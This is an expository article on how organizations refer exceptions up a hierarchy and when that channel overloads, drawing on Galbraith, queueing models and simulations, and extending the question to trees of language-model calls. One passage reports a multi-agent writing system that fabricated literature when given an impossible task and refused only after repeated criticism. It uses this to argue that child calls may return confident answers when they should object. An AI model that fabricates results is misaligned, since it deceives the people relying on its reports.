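# Referring exceptions up a hierarchy: overload, rationing, and the case of trees of AI model calls

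## Why organizations refer exceptions upward

Organizations divide work among people who each see only part of it, and they issue rules, plans and targets so that the parts fit together. Those instructions don't cover every case. A case they don't cover is an exception, and people ordinarily pass it to a higher level for a decision, which managers call referral or escalation. A superior can settle only so many cases in a week, and nothing keeps the number of exceptions below that limit. When exceptions arrive at least as fast as the superior can settle them, the referral channel is overloaded, and the people below must wait or act without an answer.

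Jay Galbraith, an American organization theorist, gave the standard account of this process. He worked on it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1960s and set it out briefly in a 1974 article, *Organization Design*, which sought to explain why the form of an organization varies with the uncertainty of its task. Galbraith argued that firms adopt costlier forms because the simple form becomes overloaded. Some people who build AI systems have since read his account. In some of these systems, one language-model call splits up a task and several others work on the pieces. A call that receives a bad piece may have reason to send it back.

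### Taylor, Simon and March

The engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1903) called this practice the "exception principle" in *Shop Management*, long before there was a theory of it. He described the manager of a big firm, who sits behind "an ocean of letters and reports" and initials every paper because he believes this keeps him in touch with the business. Taylor wanted him to receive only condensed reports that compare current results with earlier ones. An assistant would first mark the unusually good and bad results in these reports, so that the manager had time for policy and for judging the important people under him.

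Taylor's exception differs slightly from Galbraith's. It is a figure that departs from an average and that someone near the top picks out of a report, whereas Galbraith's is a case that a worker has no instructions for and refers upward. Taylor also offered his principle as practical advice and did not explain what makes exceptions more or less frequent.

From the 1940s onward, Herbert Simon argued that people can attend to, remember and work out very little compared with what their problems demand, and that organizations exist partly to make up for this. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Simon described how. Much of what an organization does consists of programs, which are settled sequences of steps that a familiar event sets off with hardly any thought, as when a clerk fills a standard order. An unfamiliar event sets off a search for a response, and searching uses up attention,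 which is scarce. March and Simon also distinguished coordination by plan from coordination by feedback, in which people pass new information to one another as the work proceeds. They expected organizations to rely more on feedback as conditions became harder to predict. Galbraith's *Organization Design* names Simon's theory of cognitive limits as its guiding influence.

### Galbraith's model

Everything in the model depends on task uncertainty, which Galbraith's 1977 book defines as the gap between the information that a task requires and the information that the organization already has (quoted in Daft and Lengel, 1986, *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*). Uncertainty therefore varies with the organization as well as the task, so the same bridge is a less uncertain job for a firm that has built ten like it. According to Kumar Kunal Kamal's review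 of the book, the amount of information required depends on the diversity of the outputs, the level of performance that the organization aims at, and the division of labour. A firm that makes more kinds of product, sets itself tighter deadlines or splits the work more finely needs more information to do the job.

The gap matters because it limits planning. A firm that knew everything at the start could make all its decisions then. Otherwise, it must learn as the work proceeds, and each thing it learns may force it to revise an earlier decision about schedules, resources or priorities. This leads to Galbraith's central proposition that, for a given level of performance, greater uncertainty requires decision-makers to exchange more information during the work. In a large organization, they cannot talk to everyone whose work affects theirs, because there are too many such people. They need ways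 to coordinate with less communication, which Galbraith discusses in order.

In the model, managers first set rules for recurring situations they can foresee, so that each worker can act, and count on others to act, without asking. When no rule fits a case, the worker refers it up the hierarchy, where someone makes a fresh decision. The hierarchy can deal with new cases only as long as the rules keep routine ones away from it.

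As new situations become more common, the organization stops prescribing actions and instead sets targets, such as a completion date or a budget, and lets the people below choose how to meet them. Workers can then settle many cases that they would otherwise have referred upward, as long as they respect the target. Boeing's commercial airplane division worked this way on the 707 and 727, according to a case study that Galbraith (1968) summarizes in *Achieving Integration Through Information Systems*. Central planners set due dates so that design, fabrication, assembly and the other stages would follow one another, and the departments made most of their own decisions, subject to those dates.

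When a department cannot meet its target date through any choice within its discretion, the target itself becomes the exception, and the department refers it to whoever set it. Resolving such a referral is likely to take a lot of work, since moving one date usually means moving others.

Targets go wrong faster when the task is less predictable, as Galbraith wrote of schedules. One of his examples is a medical clinic that the researcher John Rockart studied, where a central staff of twenty booked patients with many specialists. The bookings took account of every department, but the schedule went out of date as patients failed to appear and doctors were called away. Doctors were idle for an average of fifteen minutes a day, while patients waited thirty minutes per appointment. The clinic then adopted a system that updated the schedule continuously, at an extra cost of about $75,000 a year.

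The prediction of overload rests on one more assumption, that the hierarchy's capacity stays roughly the same. As an invented example, suppose a department handles 400 cases a week and its manager can settle 30 referrals. If rules and targets cover 95% of the cases, 20 go up and the manager copes. If new products cut coverage to 90%, referrals double to 40 and the manager falls behind by 10 a week. Delays begin well before referrals reach the manager's capacity, as queueing theory explains. Galbraith argues that once overloaded, the organization must choose among four remedies, two that make exceptions rarer and two that increase the capacity to handle them.

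### Why the case goes to someone who sees every affected unit

Organizations refer unfamiliar cases upward even though the worker who has the case often knows the most about it. According to Galbraith, they do so because nobody can judge an action from inside one unit when work is divided. Whether a change to a part is a good idea depends on what the people who machine, assemble and test it are doing.

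Galbraith gives an example from a job shop, a factory that makes many products in small batches. A dispatcher must choose the next job for a free machine, and he makes a sensible choice from the queue in front of him. An hour later a rush order arrives from another department and interrupts the job, so the machine has to be set up twice. If he had known about the rush order, he could have chosen a 45-minute job and avoided the interruption. His information was current, but it was what Galbraith calls local, and the decision called for global information, meaning knowledge of the situation in all departments.

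A referral takes a case to someone with global information when that information does not reach the people handling the case. The case therefore needs to climb only as far as the lowest level that oversees every unit the decision affects. A clash between two machines in one workshop goes to the foreman. A clash between design and assembly goes to whoever is in charge of both, who may sit near the top. As a result, the exceptions with the widest effects collect where the fewest people are available to settle them. A firm with capable supervisors and hundreds of idle management hours lower down can still have a queue outside one office.

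A broader view comes with worse knowledge of each part. The clinic's central schedulers, for example, saw all the departments, but their information about each was out of date. A superior who settles a referral likewise relies on what the worker put in it, and may make a decision that suits the whole organization but rests on outdated or incomplete knowledge of the part.

### What kind of claim the overload claim is

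Galbraith's article deduces that hierarchies become overloaded, though this is sometimes presented as an empirical finding. He assumes that attention is limited and that uncertainty produces exceptions, and he infers that a hierarchy of fixed capacity must fail at some level of uncertainty. The inference is sound if the premises hold, but it does not establish what that level is for a real hierarchy or whether real hierarchies often reach it.

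Galbraith's evidence comes from a 1967 study by Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch that compared firms in the plastics, food and container industries. He takes a successful firm from each industry, uses the share of new products as a measure of uncertainty, and lists how each firm coordinates its departments. All three use rules, hierarchy, planning and direct contact between managers. They differ in the other methods they use and in how many of their managers are "integrators", whose job is to get departments to agree.

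| Industry | New products in the past ten years | Additional devices | Integrators as a share of managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastics | 35% | Teams at three levels; an integrating department | 22% |
| Food | 20% | Task forces; individual integrators | 17% |
| Containers | 0% | None | 0% |

The theory predicts this ordering. But the comparison includes no count of referrals, no waiting times and no overloaded manager. It covers successful firms that already had the extra devices, so we have to assume that their managers would have been overloaded without them. Another explanation also fits the figures, and three firms are too few to tell which is right. In his 1968 paper, Galbraith distinguished two problems: the total uncertainty of the work, which adds to the load of decisions, and the difference in uncertainty between departments, which makes it hard for them to cooperate because their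 people come to see things differently. He cited Lawrence and Lorsch for the second. A plastics firm may need integrators because its researchers and factory managers cannot agree, even if its managing director has plenty of time.

The Boeing case comes closer to showing the mechanism because it follows one organization over time. After 1964, airlines wanted jets quickly, and the division cut the slack from its schedules while the work remained uncertain. Galbraith reports that this left the organization vulnerable to disruption, and that the division responded by installing a far more detailed central scheduling system on the 747. This is only one case, and Galbraith also proposed the theory it supports.

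### Later tests

Later researchers tested the broader proposition that people process more information when their work is more uncertain. Daft and Lengel list many studies that support it. Several found that work units with more varied tasks processed more information, and Van de Ven, Delbecq and Koenig found in 1976 that communication within departments rose as their members depended more on one another. These results support the first half of Galbraith's argument. They don't show whether the hierarchy was congested, because communication could also have risen if colleagues relieved it by talking among themselves.

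Kraut and Streeter, in *Coordination in Large Scale Software Development*, surveyed the software divisions of a single telecommunications research company. Usable answers from 563 people gave them 65 projects with at least two respondents each. Staff on technically uncertain projects, and on projects that depended heavily on other groups, reported being poorly informed and poorly coordinated. Projects relied more on documents, delivery schedules and error tracking when the work was certain, which agrees with the idea that rules and plans cover less as uncertainty grows.

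The findings on informal talk did not fit the theory. Projects used it heavily whether or not their work was certain, and respondents thought it especially valuable when the work was certain. However, a wide network of contacts outside the project improved the flow of information most where uncertainty was high. The data are people's ratings of their own projects at one time in one company, so they cannot show what caused what. They do suggest that staff on uncertain projects lacked information they needed, but respondents were not asked whether an overworked superior was the reason.

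### Objections to the theory

Galbraith's account treats an exception as a question with an answer that somebody can find. Daft and Lengel doubt that this describes much of what managers face. They distinguish uncertainty, in which a manager does not know the value of some variable, from equivocality, in which a situation has several conflicting interpretations and the manager does not know which variables there are. Managers who want to know why their clerks are leaving can run a survey. If they are considering whether to buy a competitor, they may find that no data will settle the question and that they can only argue until they share a view of it. If Daft and Lengel are right, a count of exceptions can badly understate the load, since one equivocal case may take several meetings and come back afterwards.

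Galbraith argues that dividing work creates interdependence, which in turn creates a need for communication. In *Organization design* (2012), Phanish Puranam, Marlo Raveendran and Thorbjørn Knudsen separate the interdependence of tasks from that of the people who do them, and argue that even people who depend on each other may not need to exchange any information. In their account, the need comes from epistemic interdependence, where one person must predict what another will do in order to choose well.

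Suppose one factory makes bolts and another makes nuts, both to the same published thread standard. Each product is useless without the other, but neither factory needs information from the other. Similarly, when two salespeople share a bonus, each one's pay depends on the other's work, but if each does best by selling as much as possible, neither gains by learning the other's plans.

This objection seriously weakens any attempt to infer the load from an organization chart. Two firms with equally uncertain work and equally fine divisions of labour might send very different numbers of cases upward, depending on where the lines between jobs fall and how much each worker must guess about the rest. But the objection doesn't affect the last step of the deduction, that the channel overloads if exceptions arrive faster than anyone can settle them, whatever their cause.

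A worker can refer a problem to the person who oversees all the affected units only if someone knows which units those are. *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design*, a 2020 review, traces current ideas of interdependence to a period when managers understood the task almost perfectly and could design the organization around it. When work is unpredictable, managers understand it less well, so the rule about where to send a case becomes less reliable. Kamal adds that Galbraith neglects the quality of the information and the possibility that people misuse it. Workers sometimes refer a case to escape blame, or keep quiet about one to hide a mistake, and the model doesn't account for either.

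### The same question about language-model calls

In the AI version of the problem, the hierarchy is a tree of calls. A call is one run of a language model on one piece of text. The model can read only a limited amount of text in each call. Engineers call this limit the context window and measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When a program uses one call to split a task and others to work on the parts, the first call is the parent and the others are its children. A child may split its own part again, which adds another level to the tree.

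Suppose a town asks whether it should replace its forty diesel buses with electric ones. The parent assigns one question to each of three children: what the new buses would cost, whether the depot's electricity supply could charge them overnight, and how much the town would save on fuel. The first child returns a price. The second replies that the town has two depots with different supplies and that the question doesn't specify which one. The third replies that the savings depend on the length of the routes, which the question doesn't include, and that long routes might require more than forty buses. The last two replies are objections, which are messages in which a child reports that its subtask is unclear, impossible or mistaken.

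The third child's objection also affects the first child's answer, since a larger fleet costs more. The first child was given only its own question, so it could not take the objection into account. Only the parent call receives all the parts, so the objection has to go to the parent, for the same reason that a clash between design and assembly goes to the manager over both.

Factored cognition is the idea of answering hard questions through a tree of small, separate pieces of thinking. Ought, a research organization founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, developed it from about 2018, drawing on proposals by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Ought wanted to know how much difficult reasoning could be divided into parts that a worker can handle without seeing the whole. In its early trials the workers were people, who each had a few minutes with a fragment of the problem. The approach depends on the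 fragments being nearly independent, and where they are not, the workers who receive them will have reason to object.

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) explicitly connects AI model calls to organization theory. Citing both Galbraith and March and Simon, the paper describes the limits of a model with a bounded context window as "directly analogous to human bounded rationality" and concludes that the structure among the calls is the thing to design. It argues for the analogy without testing it, and discloses that the multi-agent writing system it describes composed the text under Waites's direction.

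That system was once given an impossible assignment, to synthesize literature from raw search transcripts. It first tried to make the content up, and moved toward refusing the task and proposing alternatives only over five rounds of criticism from its checking agents. A child with a bad subtask may therefore return a confident answer when it should have objected, so a parent may receive few objections even when its subtasks are bad.

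If children do object when they should, the parent is limited by a fixed context window, much as Galbraith's manager is limited by a fixed working week. The number of objections grows with the number of children and with the share of subtasks that the parent has specified badly. The window may not hold all the objections and still leave room for deciding what to do about them.

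## Estimating whether the channel will saturate

A few weeks of records are enough to estimate roughly whether a referral channel will overload. The load is the number of exceptions that arrive per day, and the capacity is the number the manager can settle per day. Utilisation is load divided by capacity, and the channel is overloaded when utilisation reaches 1.

### One manager

In an invented example, a team of ten workers each do eight tasks a day. Their manager has four hours a day for exceptions and needs 15 minutes for each, so the manager's capacity is 16 exceptions a day. The load depends on how many of the team's 80 daily tasks raise an exception.

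| Tasks that raise an exception | Exceptions per day | Utilisation | Average time to an answer | Days to clear 16 extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 0.5 | 30 minutes | 2 |
| 15% | 12 | 0.75 | 60 minutes | 4 |
| 18% | 14.4 | 0.9 | 150 minutes | 10 |
| 20% | 16 | 1 | No limit | No spare capacity |

The times to an answer come from M/M/1, the simplest standard model of a queue, in which cases arrive at random and one person takes a random amount of time to settle each. The average number of cases with the manager is then utilisation/(1 − utilisation), which is one case at 0.5, three at 0.75 and nine at 0.9. On average, a worker with a new case waits for the manager to settle that many cases and then the new one, at an average of 15 minutes each. At 0.9 that is ten cases, or 150 minutes. In general, the average time to an answer is 15/(1 − utilisation) minutes.

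These minutes include only the manager's exception time. If the manager spreads the four hours evenly over an eight-hour day, 150 minutes of exception time take five hours by the clock. At a utilisation of 0.9, one case in twenty takes more than 450 minutes, much longer than the average and nearly two days' worth of exception time.

The average wait rises faster as exceptions become more common. Increasing the exception rate from 10% to 15% adds half an hour, and going from there to 18% adds another hour and a half. At 20%, exceptions arrive on average exactly as fast as the manager can settle them, but the average wait grows without limit. The manager can't use a quiet morning's idle time to settle a busy afternoon's exceptions, so busy spells add to the queue and there is no spare capacity to work it off.

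### How far to trust the formula

The formula holds if exceptions arrive independently at a steady average rate, handling times follow an exponential distribution, the manager takes cases in the order they arrive and works at a constant speed, and workers wait until they get an answer. An exponential distribution means that many cases are short and a few are long, with about one in twenty taking more than 45 minutes.

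*A flow model of corporate activity with delays* starts from the observation that employees get through tasks faster when queues are long, partly because they take fewer breaks. A manager with a full inbox may therefore do somewhat better than the formula predicts. Working faster raises capacity a little, but there is still a limit.

A few long cases can raise the average time to an answer even if the average handling time stays the same. Suppose that nineteen exceptions in twenty take 10 minutes and the twentieth takes 110. The average is still 15 minutes, but at a utilisation of 0.9 the average time to an answer rises from 150 minutes to 225, because everyone who arrives during a long case must wait for it to finish. Daft and Lengel's equivocal cases, which no data can settle, are likely to take long, and some will come back. If one answer in ten leads to a further referral, a load of 12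 a day becomes 13.3, and the average time to each answer rises from 60 minutes to 90.

Exceptions also arrive in bursts, because a single cause can produce many of them. For example, a faulty drawing may send several workers to the manager on the same morning. Suppose one bad day leaves the manager with 16 more cases than usual. At a utilisation of 0.5, the manager has room for eight extra cases a day and clears the backlog in two days. At 0.9, there is room for only 1.6 a day, so clearing the backlog takes ten days, and another burst may well arrive in the meantime. The formula leaves out these bursts, so it gives too low a figure for channels that have them.

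Errors in the inputs can be just as serious. In one week the invented team does 400 tasks. If 72 of them raise an exception, the observed rate is 18%, but with a sample this small the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 22%. That range covers utilisations from 0.7 to 1.1, so a week of counting can't show whether the manager will cope. Twelve weeks at the same rate would narrow the range to about 17% to 19%. The manager's estimate of the time per case also needs care. If each exception really takes 17 minutes, because the manager has to find out what the worker left out of the referral, capacity falls to about 14 exceptions and the team is already overloaded at 18%.

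### Several levels

In a taller hierarchy, the load at each level depends on how many cases the managers below do not settle. If every manager has s subordinates and passes up a share r of the cases received, each step up multiplies the load per manager by s × r. The load therefore grows unless r is at most 1/s. With ten subordinates each, managers must settle at least 90% of the cases they receive to keep the load from growing.

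If 100 first-level managers each receive 12 cases a day, and managers at each level pass up 20% of their cases, ten second-level managers receive 24 each and the manager at the top receives 48. With the capacity of 16 from the earlier example, both upper levels are overloaded. Load per manager is the number to watch, because the firm's total falls at each step, from 1,200 to 240 to 48, and could easily hide the overload.

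Cases that reach senior managers probably take longer as well, since they are harder and affect more units. If each step up doubled the time per case, each level would have to settle 95% of its cases to keep the hours per manager from growing.

Even good supervisors may be unable to settle 90% of cases, because they can't decide those that affect units outside their control. The share r therefore depends partly on how often problems cross the boundaries between units.

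### Queues at every level

A case that climbs several levels may wait at each one. Beggs (2001), in *Queues and Hierarchies*, studied the best structure for a hierarchy whose workers differ in the range of tasks they can perform. Letting unskilled workers handle most tasks can save money, but a task they cannot handle may take longer because it passes through several layers before reaching someone who can.

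Patacconi (2005), in *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies*, points out that on Beggs's analysis an organization that wants faster answers need not remove layers, since hiring more low-ability workers also shortens the queues and may be cheaper. For example, suppose that a case climbs three levels, each with an average handling time of 15 minutes, and that utilisation is 0.9 at the lowest level and 0.75 at the other two. By the formula, the case takes 150 + 60 + 60 = 270 minutes on average. Removing the middle level saves 60 minutes at best, since someone else must take on its work. Giving the lowest level a fifth more hours brings its utilisation down to 0.75 and saves 90 minutes.

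Sending every task directly to the most capable person avoids passing tasks up the hierarchy but concentrates the load. *Depth-Workload Tradeoffs for Workforce Organization*, which studies workers who forward tasks to one another, gives this as its extreme case, in which the best worker has the highest possible workload.

A firm may have good reason to tolerate an overloaded top office. *Coordination and delay in hierarchies* (Patacconi, 2009) models managers who spend time coordinating their subordinates to keep them from duplicating one another's work. This coordination adds to the wage bill and delays the work. An hour of it from a senior manager affects far more of the organization than an hour from a junior manager, so a firm that cares mainly about its wage bill leaves much of the coordinating to the top. The resulting bottleneck does more harm when decisions are urgent. Under the model's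 conditions, the best design then moves coordination down the hierarchy, and when only delay matters, managers at every level spend the same time on it.

Patacconi also finds that when specialization brings large gains, urgency can make the best hierarchy flatter, with more subordinates per manager. A flatter hierarchy has fewer queues, but its s × r condition is stricter. At a span of 15, each level must settle just over 93% of its cases to keep the load from growing. The main model explains why a firm might choose to overload its senior managers, but it cannot predict waiting times because it follows a single task from start to finish and has no queue of arriving cases.

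### Pooling

Managers can sometimes shorten the wait without working more hours by sharing a queue. Suppose two managers like the one in the example each receive 12 exceptions a day, so their workers wait 60 minutes on average. If the managers pool their cases and whoever is free takes the next one, the average wait falls to about 34 minutes, because neither manager is idle while cases wait for the other.

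Pooling works only if each manager can settle the other's cases almost as quickly as their own. If pooling raises the average handling time from 15 minutes to 17, because both managers deal with unfamiliar work, the average time to an answer is 61 minutes and the gain disappears.

*Economics of Information Processing in Operations Organizations* (Lederer, 2019) builds a model of a whole hierarchy around this trade-off. Each department is an M/M/1 queue that receives data from the departments below it. Merging flows of data makes better use of capacity, but departments with more subordinates handle more varied data and work less efficiently. Lederer looks for the number of levels, the spans and the capacities that minimize the combined cost of capacity and delay.

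In the resulting hierarchy, utilisation falls towards the top. Fewer departments there share any added capacity, so the same spending reduces delay more than it would lower down. Senior managers should therefore be less busy than junior ones, whereas Galbraith's theory predicts congestion at the top. The result depends on capacity costing the same at every level, and Lederer accepts that pay rising steeply with seniority could reverse it.

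When Lederer quadrupled the cost of delay in a numerical example with 100 sources of data, the best hierarchy had roughly half the delay with only 10% more capacity. When the flow of data rose tenfold, capacity rose about ninefold, and data took about a third as long to travel from the bottom to the top. The shape of the hierarchy changed little in either case. These results come from a model, not from measurements of firms, but they agree with the arithmetic for a single manager, where a modest amount of spare capacity greatly reduces waiting.

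Lederer assumes that each department sends data upward at the same rate, however many subordinates report to it. This amounts to setting r at exactly 1/s, so unsettled cases cannot build up from one level to the next. The model therefore does not explain how a hierarchy keeps cases away from the top.

The models also disagree about s. Spans widen towards the top in Lederer's hierarchy but narrow in Patacconi's as long as extra subordinates don't make coordination too much more valuable. Patacconi cites Galbraith's figures for North American oil refineries, where spans narrowed from foreman to general foreman and again to superintendent. Evidence from one industry isn't enough to decide between the models, so anyone estimating the load on a real hierarchy should count s and r at each level.

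### When a backlog produces more exceptions

Unsettled problems can cause new ones, so the rate of exceptions can depend on the queue, which the calculations so far leave out. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) includes this feedback in a simulation of software teams whose human developers supervise AI agents. The agents write features, fix bugs and escalate some of their work to a developer. As they work, the code accumulates technical debt, meaning shortcuts and clutter that make later changes harder.

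The simulation runs for 104 one-week rounds. In slightly simplified notation, the equations for escalation are:

- Average number of new escalations in week t = p × (2 − δ) × W(t)
- Q(t) = max(0, Q(t − 1) + new escalations − escalations settled)
- δ = 1 − (1 − δmin) × D^1.5

W is the number of features, bug fixes and architecture proposals that the agents complete in the week, p is the basic escalation rate per item, and Q is the number of escalations waiting. D, the total debt carried over from the previous week, is the sum of the technical debt, the architecture backlog and the escalation backlog, capped at 1. Herbold measures the escalation backlog as Q divided by the number of escalations that the developers could settle in a week if they did nothing else.

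With no debt, δ is 1 and agents escalate at the basic rate. As debt builds, δ falls towards its floor, δmin, and each item becomes more likely to produce an escalation. If the developers fall behind, the queue adds to the debt and raises the escalation rate further. Technical debt can start this process without any queue. At the middle setting, each new feature adds 0.06 to technical debt, so a team that completes 12 features a week and never cleans up its code reaches the maximum in the second week.

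The feedback is limited, because debt can raise the escalation rate by at most 6%, 23% or 40% at the values Herbold uses for δmin (0.94, 0.77 and 0.60). Whether that overloads a channel depends on how busy it already was. For the manager in the earlier example, at a utilisation of 0.75, a 6% increase in exceptions lengthens the average time to an answer from 60 minutes to 73. A 23% increase lengthens it to about 194 minutes, and a 40% increase overloads the channel. At a utilisation of 0.5, the same 40% increase would only lengthen the average from 30 minutes to 50.

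Most of the simulated projects should produce few escalations. Agents escalate between 1% and 3% of their items, and each escalation takes a developer between one and four hours. At the middle settings, 12 features a week lead to about one escalation a month, which takes two hours. Escalations from features take up a full-time developer only at the extreme setting of 1,000 features a week, where they require 40 hours a week before any effect of debt.

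Capacity can shrink, however, because developers handle escalations only after they have talked to one another, monitored the agents and reviewed architecture proposals. Monitoring takes up to 2.5 hours a week per agent. At that maximum, a single full-time developer with 12 agents and no proposals to review has 10 hours left, enough for five two-hour escalations. With 15 agents, there is time for only one. Adding an agent can therefore increase the number of escalations while reducing the time available to handle them. The manager example leaves out this effect because it fixes the available time at four hours.

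Herbold searched for the cheapest team in each of 432 scenarios. The cost per feature was 4.8 times as high under the harshest debt settings as under the mildest. Most of the increase came from bugs that reached users, since debt makes agents introduce more bugs and reviews catch fewer. Herbold doesn't report a separate result for the escalation queue, so we can't tell from this figure how much the feedback between backlog and escalations contributed.

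The simulation is also poorly suited to showing a runaway queue. Once the backlog reaches a full week's work, lengthening it adds no more debt. The search also favours teams that keep up with demand at low cost, so badly overloaded teams are unlikely to appear in the results. The escalation rates come from records of real coding sessions, but Herbold had to assume the hours per escalation because nobody had estimated them.

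## Recognising an overloaded channel

The queueing formula describes workers who wait as long as it takes to get an answer, but real workers have deadlines, and many eventually stop waiting and do something else. Depending on what they do, an overloaded channel produces late work, faulty work or no work at all. A manager who looks only for a long queue may therefore miss the overload.

### One exception in the Virtual Design Team

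In the early 1990s, researchers at Stanford University used Galbraith's theory to build the Virtual Design Team, a computer simulation of engineering projects. A user describes a project's activities, the people who carry them out and the chain of command. The program works out how long the project takes, how much labour it uses and how many problems nobody corrects. *The "Virtual Design Team"* (Jin, Levitt and colleagues, 1994) explains how the program handles an exception.

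Suppose a simulated engineer finishes a piece of piping design. The program represents the time the work takes but not its content, so it decides at random whether the piece passes its check. The chance of failure depends on how complex the activity is and how well the engineer's skills match it. If the piece fails, the engineer sends an exception to a manager and waits. The more centralized the project, the more likely the exception is to go to the design manager near the top rather than to a subteam leader.

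The exception joins requests for information, meeting notices and irrelevant messages in the manager's in-tray. The manager chooses the next item by one of four rules. Jin and colleagues base how often the manager uses each rule on what they call limited field observations of design managers.

| Rule for choosing the next item | How often the manager uses it |
|---|---|
| Priority alone | 50% |
| Time in the in-tray, weighted by priority | 20% |
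| Whatever lies on top of the pile | 20% |
| Random choice | 10% |

A low-priority exception is unlikely to be picked soon under these rules. Suppose the tray holds 20 items and others rank above the exception under the first three rules. It can then be picked only at random, so its chance of being next is 10% × 1/20, or 0.5%. In a tray of four items, the chance would be 2.5%. The odds improve once the exception has waited long enough to be picked under the second rule, but by then the engineer may have moved on.

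When the manager reaches the exception, the manager tells the engineer to rework the failed piece, correct it or ignore the failure, and the engineer complies. If no answer arrives within a set time, the engineer ignores the failure and starts the next task, a rule that Jin and colleagues call "delegation by default".

### How delay turns into defects

Anyone who watches only the schedule will not notice the ignored failure. The project may even finish sooner than if the manager had answered, because nobody spends time on rework. The simulation records the failure in a measure called verification quality, which is the number of ignored exceptions divided by the total number of exceptions, so a high value means poor quality.

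We can use the queue in the previous section, where the manager settles 16 exceptions a day in four hours, to estimate how fast unanswered cases accumulate. Suppose workers give up after half a working day, which includes two hours of the manager's exception time, and the manager still settles the cases they abandon. In the M/M/1 model, the share of cases that take longer than T minutes is e^(−T × (1 − utilisation)/15).

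| Exceptions per day | Utilisation | Share unanswered after two hours | Failures ignored by default per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 14% | 1.6 |
| 14.4 | 0.9 | 45% | 6.5 |

From the first row to the last, the number of exceptions nearly doubles, but the number of failures ignored by default rises more than fortyfold. The manager still has spare capacity in the last row, so serious damage can start before the channel is strictly overloaded.

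Discarding abandoned cases would save the manager time but make the overload harder to see. If 20 exceptions arrive each day, at least four must go unanswered. The answers workers do receive all arrive within half a day, so the average time to an answer looks tolerable, but only because it excludes the unanswered cases that would have raised it.

Ignored failures can cause new exceptions, as technical debt does in Herbold's simulation. Chachere, Kunz and Levitt (2004), in *Observation, Theory, and Simulation of Integrated Concurrent Engineering*, describe a supervisor whose subordinates all work on complex tasks at once. The supervisor's backlog grows until nobody reviews the exceptions properly, and the resulting problems spread to everyone in the group. Some may surface months later, in work that seems unrelated to the original question.

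### Tests of the simulation

Jin and colleagues tested the model on three industrial design projects, varying one or two features at a time and averaging three to five runs with different random numbers. For a petroleum refinery, they compared an organization with and without voice mail. In one version of the organization, voice mail cut the average simulated duration from 182 working days to 174, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 1.8 days over three runs. Galbraith's theory predicts a change in this direction.

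Jin and colleagues tested centralization in a simulation of the design of a subsea oil module. In theory, centralization lengthens a project because senior managers see more of it and so order rework more often, and because subteams wait longer for their answers. In the simulation, high centralization made the project 4% longer than low centralization did, while the project's own manager predicted 17%. Jin and colleagues accept this as the right order of magnitude.

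That reading is generous, because the simulated effect is about a quarter of the manager's, and the manager's figure was a forecast. Nobody carried out the same project twice under different policies. The test shows that the simulated effect is in the same direction as the one an experienced manager predicted.

Centralization can be worthwhile even when it makes a project longer, because some of the extra time may go to repairs that a subteam leader with a narrower view would have skipped. But if senior managers are too overloaded to answer in time, engineers ignore the failures by default, and the project loses the time spent waiting without getting the repairs. Decentralized decisions are then likely to give better quality as well as shorter delays, even though the people who make them see less of the project.

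Later tests covered more projects but were of the same kind. Levitt, Christiansen and colleagues (1994), in *The Virtual Design Team*, found that the simulation's results for large facility projects were qualitatively consistent with organization theory and with the judgement of experienced managers. *The Virtual Design Team* (1995), a journal article on the same program, reports similar agreement from more than ten projects. Levitt, Thomsen and colleagues (1999), in *Simulating Project Work Processes and Organizations*, extended the model to less routine work and applied it to two subsystems of a satellite launch vehicle. They describe this case as "initial evidence" that the model can predict organizational breakdowns.

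The simulation's agreement with Galbraith's theory mostly shows that the program does what the researchers intended, because they wrote the theory into it. The managers' judgements are more independent support, but they too are opinions about what would happen. The simulation therefore helps explain how overload could turn into defects, but it can't reliably predict how many defects a particular project will have.

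### A team without the predicted bottleneck

Chachere and colleagues found a case where the simulation predicted too much waiting. Specialists in Team-X, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, work together in one room and produce early designs for space missions in less than a tenth of the time the laboratory's previous process took. The researchers watched three design sessions, interviewed participants and surveyed them about their hours. They then built a simulated team with 15 engineering stations, a facilitator and a proposal manager, and adjusted it to match the hours the real team reported.

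The simulated engineers spent about 10% of their time waiting for management decisions. In the real sessions, the researchers saw almost no delay they could attribute to a management bottleneck. They say the results differ because the simulation sends every exception up the hierarchy, whereas Team-X engineers take technical problems to whoever has the relevant expertise, often in short side conversations. Managers still advise on what the organization wants.

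The 10% might be roughly what an ordinary project would gain by working this way, but Chachere and colleagues say they need more data to measure it. Team-X is an unusual group, and the simulation left out other features of its work, such as meetings called on the spot. The comparison gives another reason to distrust a forecast of overload based on the organization chart, since people may settle exceptions among themselves. In that case, the load moves to the experts they consult, who can have long queues without managing anyone. Chachere and colleagues warn that planners used to hierarchies will underestimate this load.

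Chachere and colleagues propose response latency, the time between a request for information and the reply, as a basic measure of how well any such team works. They give no measured latencies, so a manager cannot use their study to judge when a delay is too long.

### Ways of coping with too much input

When overloaded, the simulated managers only let items queue, favour the urgent ones and fail to reach some of the others. In *Information Input Overload and Psychopathology* (1960), the psychologist James G. Miller identified a wider range of responses to information that arrives too fast. The examples here apply these responses to a manager with too many referrals.

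| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | The manager never opens some referrals |
| Error | The manager misreads a case and gives the wrong answer |
| Queuing | The manager leaves cases for a quieter day |
| Filtering | The manager answers only cases about safety |
| Approximation | The manager replies "use your judgement" to a question that needs a precise answer |
| Multiple channels | The manager asks a deputy to take half the cases |
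| Escape | The manager stops reading messages or stays away from the office |

Several of these responses to overload leave no backlog. A manager who approves everything at a glance has an empty in-tray and replies quickly, so the only sign of overload is that the answers are bad.

Miller and his colleagues also ran experiments in which they gave people information at increasing speed and measured their output. According to *Coping with Information Load* (Rudd and Rudd, 1986), output generally rose with input at first and then fell at quite high speeds, though in a few cases it did not fall. Miller thought that living systems of every size showed similar curves. In 1953, for example, Brock, Coombs and Eccles found that a nerve cell in a cat kept up with 28 electrical pulses a second but responded to only every second pulse at 42, so its output fell to 21. On a much larger scale, Richard Meier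 described how the American Stock Exchange's information handling broke down in 1959 after orders suddenly quadrupled. Similar curves do not prove a common cause, however, since a nerve cell needs time to recover after each pulse and a stock exchange has no such limit.

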